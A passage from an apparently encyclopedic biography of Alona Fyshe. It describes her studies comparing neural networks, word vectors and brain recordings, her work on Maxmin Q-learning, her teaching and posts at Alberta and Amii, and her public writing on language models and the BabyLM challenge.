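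Agreement with the Skip-gram vectors generally rose from layer to layer. It peaked at 94% in the network VGG 16 and 93% in ResNet 50, both at the last layer measured. In Inception V3 it peaked at 90%, several layers before the end. Chance was 50%. Skip-gram, GloVe and the cross-lingual vectors scored within a percentage point or two of each other, and the RNN vectors did worse, as they had on brain data.

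Even VGG 16's first layer scored above chance, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that man-made objects have more straight lines and natural ones more curves, so detecting simple shapes is enough to tell some pairs apart. In that layer, correlations were only slightly higher for correct pairs than for swapped pairs. In later layers, correlations for correct pairs grew while those for swapped pairs stayed about the same.

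The networks could score high without learning everything the word vectors contain. Most random pairs of concepts are as different as a sandwich and a dog, so a network can pass many tests by getting broad categories right. The result is still interesting because the networks received no information in training about which labels were related. In CIFAR's *Creating smart computers using the human brain* (2019), Fyshe said of vision and language models that "they learn the same thing" despite their different data and training. For instance, cows and horses both appear on farms, in photographs as well as in sentences.

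Dharmaretnam and Fyshe also looked at 36 pictures that VGG 16 had mislabelled. At two intermediate layers, the network's activity was on average closer to the word vector for the right label than to the one for the label it chose, but this difference had disappeared by the last layer. This suggests that the network sometimes contained the information needed for the right label but didn't use it. The evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe continued this line of work with Chris Foster in *Words as a window* (2021).

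Transformers have since replaced convolutional networks in most leading vision systems. Designers train many of these systems on captioned pictures so that their representations of images and words match. The networks behind the 2018 result were not trained on sentences.

### Planning to say "white lamp"

The last Victoria project again studied adjectives and nouns, this time in people about to speak. Esti Blanco-Elorrieta and Liina Pylkkänen of New York University had worked on an MEG experiment comparing spoken and signed language, recorded at the university's Abu Dhabi campus. Honari-Jahromi analysed the spoken part for a master's thesis at Victoria under Fyshe. The University of Victoria's *Notice of the Final Oral Examination* (2019) lists Leila Wehbe, Fyshe's colleague from Carnegie Mellon, as external examiner. The journal article, *Neural representation of words within phrases* (2021),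 has Honari-Jahromi and Brea Chouinard of the University of Alberta as equal first authors.

Nineteen native English speakers saw pictures of a coloured object on a coloured background, such as a white lamp on green. There were five objects and five colours. Depending on the instructions, the volunteers named

- the object ("lamp")
- its colour ("white")
- both, as a phrase ("white lamp")
- the background colour and then the object, as a list ("green", "lamp").

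The list provides the control that the doctoral study lacked, because people do not combine its two words. The pictures were the same throughout, so a difference between phrases and lists can't come from the images alone. Mouth movements disturb the recording, so the analysis used only the first 700 milliseconds after a picture appeared, before people began to speak at an average of between 772 and 917 milliseconds.

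The thesis, *Decoding Semantic Representations During Production of Minimal Adjective-Noun Phrases* (2019), reports the accuracy of decoders that used all 700 milliseconds. It reports 20 volunteers, while the article reports 19.

| Task | Adjective | Noun |
|---|---|---|
| One word alone | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| List | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| Phrase | 64.4% | 70.5% |

All six scores are well above chance, so the recordings held information about words that people had not yet said. The kind of information is less certain. The decoders predicted Skip-gram vectors, but they were trained on other recordings of the same five nouns and five colours, so they could have succeeded by recognising, for example, the brain's response to the shape of a lamp, without detecting anything about what "lamp" means.

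In the article's time-resolved analysis, nouns were easier to decode than adjectives between 240 and 395 milliseconds. After 580 milliseconds, adjectives were easier to decode, probably because the brain was preparing to pronounce the first word. Both were easier to decode in two-word answers than alone, but this was equally true of lists and phrases, so Honari-Jahromi and colleagues did not attribute it to composition.

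The main finding came from temporal generalization. When people planned a phrase, a decoder trained on the noun about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared still worked at later times, up to about 400 milliseconds. This did not happen for nouns in lists, nouns alone or adjectives in any condition. Decoders trained on nouns alone also worked on nouns in phrases, but much less well on nouns in lists. In the thesis, their peak accuracy on phrases was 73.2%, higher than the 64.7% peak for nouns alone.

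Honari-Jahromi and colleagues suggested that the noun stays active because it is the head of the phrase (a white lamp is a kind of lamp). Another possible explanation is that the list task disturbs the noun's representation, because ignoring the lamp's colour to say "green, lamp" is an odd thing to do. But people started speaking about as quickly in both conditions (897 milliseconds for lists and 917 for phrases), which counts against this explanation.

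The result looks like the reverse of the doctoral study, in which the adjective's pattern returned after the phrase and the noun's did not. But the two are hard to compare, because readers in the earlier experiment saw one word at a time, whereas a picture shows object and colour together. The later recordings also stop before the phrase is complete, so they could not have shown a similar return. The new study's comparison with uncombined words provides evidence that planning a phrase changes how long the brain keeps a noun in the same form. Honari-Jahromi and colleagues proposed repeating the experiment in a language with a different word order, which would help separate the effect of being the head of the phrase from the effect of being spoken second.

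## Return to the University of Alberta and work at Amii

Fyshe had been back in Edmonton for more than two years when the study of planned speech came out in 2021. According to Edify's 2020 profile, she returned because the city had become one of Canada's three national centres for AI. The federal government created those centres through the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, a program led by CIFAR that also includes her research chair.

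### Teaching in two departments

Fyshe holds a joint appointment in computing science and psychology, and she teaches in both. She lists five courses between winter 2020 and winter 2022. Three were for psychology: Foundations of Cognitive Science, taught twice, and Machine Learning in Psychology and Neuroscience. The other two were Introduction to Machine Learning and her graduate course on machine learning and the brain. The University of Alberta's staff directory also lists AI Everywhere, a pair of courses for students from any field. In the second, student teams apply AI to problems from the community.

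Fyshe had probably been promoted to associate professor by March 2023, though sources conflict. The earliest page to use the title is a speaker biography from Destination Canada, the national tourism agency, updated on March 30, 2023. An Amii article published the same day called her an assistant professor, as did *Does ChatGPT Really Understand Us?* (Camminga, 2023), a story in the university's science magazine that October. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so the other two pages were probably out of date.

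### The chair and the posts at Amii

CIFAR appointed Fyshe to a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2018 and renewed the appointment in 2024. She is also a fellow of Amii and of CIFAR's Learning in Machines and Brains program.

The chair is separate from the professorship and the Amii fellowship. The University of Alberta reported in *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* (2026) that it had hired 25 researchers with Amii's money and CIFAR's support, and only some of them hold chairs. Amii's team list includes fellows without chairs and chair holders who are not fellows. In the vision study described below, Fyshe and Haoyan Xu thank CIFAR and Canada's science research council for funding.

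An undated Amii profile also lists Fyshe as the institute's Director of Scientific Operations, without giving her duties or the dates she held the post. She no longer appears to hold it, since the team list and CIFAR's *Adam White* both give the title to White, an Alberta computing scientist who works on reinforcement learning. The CIFAR profile can't be older than 2020, when White's chair began, but neither page gives the year of the handover.

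### Training a network on a monkey's visual cortex

Fyshe had used brain recordings to improve word vectors in the joint model of text and brain data. Federer, Zylberberg, Fyshe and Xu tried something similar with vision in *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019), which the journal *Neural Networks* published in 2020. They reasoned that convolutional networks trained to recognise objects already come to resemble the mammalian visual system, so making them more similar to it might make them more accurate.

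The recordings came from a public dataset. Other researchers had shown three anaesthetised monkeys 270 photographs, each for a tenth of a second, while electrodes recorded a total of 392 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They could record only about 39 neurons at a time.

Federer and colleagues compared patterns of similarity, much as BrainBench does. For each pair of photographs, they took the two lists of firing rates and calculated the cosine between them. This gave a 270 by 270 table of how similar the photographs look to V1. They put the same photographs through the network and made a second table from one of its early layers. Training then minimised

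λ Σ (Mᵢⱼ − Nᵢⱼ)² − Σ yₖ log ŷₖ

where M is the monkey table and N the network's. The second term is the usual measure of classification error. yₖ is 1 for the right label and 0 for all others, and ŷₖ is the probability the network gives to label k, so the term shrinks as the network becomes more confident of the right answer. (The paper prints y and ŷ the other way round, which would require the logarithm of zero.)

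Federer and colleagues adjusted the weight λ throughout training to keep the first term at a fixed fraction of the second. A fraction of one tenth worked best, and much larger fractions reduced the network's accuracy. They used the monkey term for only the first 10 of 100 passes through the training images, and keeping it for all 100 gave a similar boost.

Most of the experiments used CORnet-Z, a small network whose designers had matched its layers to areas of the visual system. It had to sort pictures into 100 categories, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. The monkeys had seen none of these pictures, so the method can be reused for a new task without new recordings.

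Each figure below is an average over ten networks with different random starting weights. Adam is a more elaborate version of gradient descent, the standard training procedure. ELU is an alternative to the network's usual activation function.

| Set-up | Without monkey data | With monkey data | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 46.5% | 49.7% | 3.2 |
| Adam | 49.2% | 50.1% | 0.9 |
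| Gradient descent, ELU | 41.8% | 47% | 5.2 |

Federer and colleagues called the gains modest but "remarkably robust". Performance improved each time, but by different amounts. Switching to Adam without any monkey data added 2.7 points, and the recordings then added less than one. The researchers also reported that the ELU gain, the largest of the three, was not statistically significant.

When Federer and colleagues deliberately mislabelled between 10% and 50% of the training pictures, networks trained with monkey data still did better than those trained without it. The recordings also improved a larger network, VGG-16. But when the researchers applied the V1 table to later layers of CORnet-Z, accuracy fell below that of a network trained without it. Recordings from two higher visual areas also made the network worse, though the researchers had not searched thoroughly for the best settings.

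#### What the network learned from the monkeys

The study's controls are its most informative part. Federer and colleagues replaced the table of monkey V1 data with three substitutes. For the first, they shuffled the data separately for each neuron, which kept the neuron's firing rates but removed any link between a rate and the photograph that caused it. The second consisted of random numbers with the same mean and spread as the V1 data (0.495 and 0.582). The third consisted of random numbers with the same spread but a mean of 5.

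The table below shows how often each network's mistakes were near misses, such as labelling a hamster as a mouse rather than a skyscraper.

| Table used in training | Mistakes within the right group of categories |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| Real V1 data | 23.9% |
| Shuffled V1 data | 23.9% |
| Random, mean and spread of V1 | 23.7% |
| Random, mean of 5 | 22.6% |

Overall accuracy followed a similar pattern, with shuffled data doing almost as well as real data and both doing better than random numbers. The benefit therefore hardly depended on what the monkeys' neurons had encoded about the photographs. Edify overstated the findings by saying that computers make fewer mistakes when they mimic the visual responses of monkey and human brains.

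Federer and colleagues suggested that the network learns a useful distribution of activity from the table. A short calculation supports this. The cosine between two long lists of random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ is about μ² / (μ² + σ²), which is 0.42 for the V1 values and 0.99 with a mean of 5. A network trained to match 0.99 has to respond almost identically to every picture, which doesn't help it tell them apart. To match 0.42, its responses have to differ a good deal. With real V1 data, activity in the early layer did vary more from picture to picture as the monkey term gained weight. But this variety can't be the whole explanation, because it kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

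Fyshe still saw promise in the general approach. In a podcast interview covered by Amii's *How Human Brain Study Shapes AI* (2022), she said that understanding the brain "could be used to help us build better models". Other researchers have since reported larger gains with language models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes a method that steers a model's internal activity along directions it shares with fMRI recordings. Across ten models, this raised accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 13 percentage points. The monkey study is a good reason to repeat the test with scrambled recordings.

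### Reinforcement learning

Some of Fyshe's Alberta research has nothing to do with language. The university and Amii specialise in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020), by Lan, Pan, Fyshe and Martha White, corrected a flaw in one of the field's standard methods.

Q-learning estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. It updates each estimate using the highest estimate available in the situation the action leads to. This makes its estimates too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often too high by chance. Maxmin Q-learning keeps several sets of estimates, takes the lowest value for each action and picks the highest of those.

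Suppose two actions are both worth 0. One set of estimates gives them 1 and −1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.4. Ordinary Q-learning with the first set would use 1. The new method takes the lower estimate for each action, 0.2 and −1, and uses the higher of these, 0.2, which is much closer to the true value. The number of sets controls the bias, and using too many makes the result too low. Lan and colleagues proved that some number of sets removes the bias while also making the estimates less variable than in Q-learning. They also found that overestimating values doesn't always hurt learning, since the effect depends on the environment.

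Fyshe later used reinforcement learning in her research on people. White lists three papers in *Adam White*, from 2023 and 2025, that he and Fyshe wrote with Thomas Ferguson on how humans explore, or try something new instead of repeating what has worked. In one of the 2025 papers, they used electrical recordings and found stronger signals of attention and learning when exploring was costly.

### Infants, photographs and language models

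Fyshe has also extended brain decoding to infants who can't yet read or talk. Camminga describes an experiment in which infants between nine and 12 months old heard single words such as "banana" and "spoon" while the researchers recorded their EEG. The team gave the same words to a language model, then trained a second model to predict, from an infant's EEG, the numbers the language model had computed for the word.

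The predictions were better than chance, but a decoder can beat chance even if the infants' and the network's responses have only a little structure in common. The result is therefore not enough to support Camminga's suggestion that the responses were more similar than different. Fyshe was more cautious, saying that the network does not do exactly what the brain does, but that the relation between them is not random.

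At the ICLR machine learning conference in April 2025, Fyshe, Cory Efird, Alex Murphy and Joel Zylberberg presented a search for "shared decodable concepts" in the brain. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of fMRI recordings from people looking at photographs, to look for the concepts that most drive brain activity. Her earlier experiments usually began instead with a list of words that the researchers had chosen. That September she advertised for a postdoctoral researcher to study language processing in the brain with large language models and brain imaging.

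### Public talks and writing

In November 2020 Edify included Fyshe in its Top 40 Under 40. In the profile, she said AI could bring people together but could also "exaggerate inequalities". She was concerned that models could pick up biases from their training data, because the internet contains a lot of racism, sexism and homophobia. She planned to discuss ethics in her computing classes. She also recalled that no woman had taught her about AI when she was an undergraduate, and hoped that seeing women succeed in the field would encourage girls to enter it.

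Her best-known public appearance is a TED talk, *Does AI actually understand us?*, which she gave at TED@DestinationCanada in New York in February 2023. It has more than 1.4 million views on TED's site. Fyshe had been preparing a talk on how researchers evaluate language models when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. She had to start again with only weeks to go, as she later recounted on *Approximately Correct*, the Amii podcast she co-hosts.

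She told the audience that several people had become completely convinced that AI understood them. One of her examples was the Google engineer who decided in 2022 that the company's language model was sentient. She said in her speaker biography that people look for meaning everywhere and "attribute more intelligence than might actually be there". According to Amii's report on the talk (2023), her proposed remedy was to compare what happens inside a model with what happens in the brain of a person who understands the same words.

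Such comparisons can't show whether a system understands language unless people agree on what understanding is. One source of disagreement is whether it requires experience of the world. In October 2023, Fyshe told Camminga that neural networks have "never opened a door" or seen a sunset. She asked whether a system without such experience can understand language about the world, and said that many people would answer no. If they are right, no degree of similarity to brain activity would be enough. Otherwise, similarity could count as evidence, though a system might also understand language in a way no brain does.

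By 2025 Fyshe had become Amii's Science Communications Fellow-in-Residence and was writing more about how models learn. In *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (September 2025), she admitted that ChatGPT's ability to reason had surprised her. She had once spent two years with a student trying to get a language model to write limericks that rhymed. She still thought the models of the time sometimes relied on memorization. She also returned to the problem of offensive output, which she now attributed partly to models learning language outside the culture in which children learn it.

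The article compares the order in which babies and language models learn words. Researchers count a word as acquired at the age when half of parents report that their child knows it. By that measure, babies first learn words that matter in their lives, such as "mommy" and "bottle". Other researchers applied a similar cutoff to language models and found that the models first learn the most frequent words, such as "on" and "his", which carry little meaning by themselves.

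Fyshe had discussed a possible response in *The BabyLM Challenge*, a May 2025 article in The Transmitter. The challenge is a contest to build the best language model from only 10 million or 100 million words. She wrote that typical models train on more than a trillion words, 1,000 times as many as an average 13-year-old has encountered. In *BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the contest's organisers treat 100 million words as a human-sized amount, which would make the ratio 10,000.

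She saw the contest as useful for universities, which can't match the budgets of large companies, and as a way to reduce the energy used in training. Many teams had tried to imitate how children learn to read, starting with simple sentences and moving on to harder ones, but this mostly didn't help. The exception was the work of Suchir Salhan and colleagues at Cambridge, who trained models to fill in missing words. They removed only nouns and verbs at first and added other kinds of word later, which is closer to the order in which babies learn. The 2024 winner drew less on child development and combined two existing training methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones.

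That year, Fyshe's group took part with a study of whether the order of training material matters for models that learn from both pictures and text. She considered the combination promising because babies also learn from what they see, but no team in the picture-and-text track beat the organisers' baseline models. In October 2025 she advertised another postdoctoral position, shared with Natalie Brito at Columbia University, to explore human development with deep learning models.
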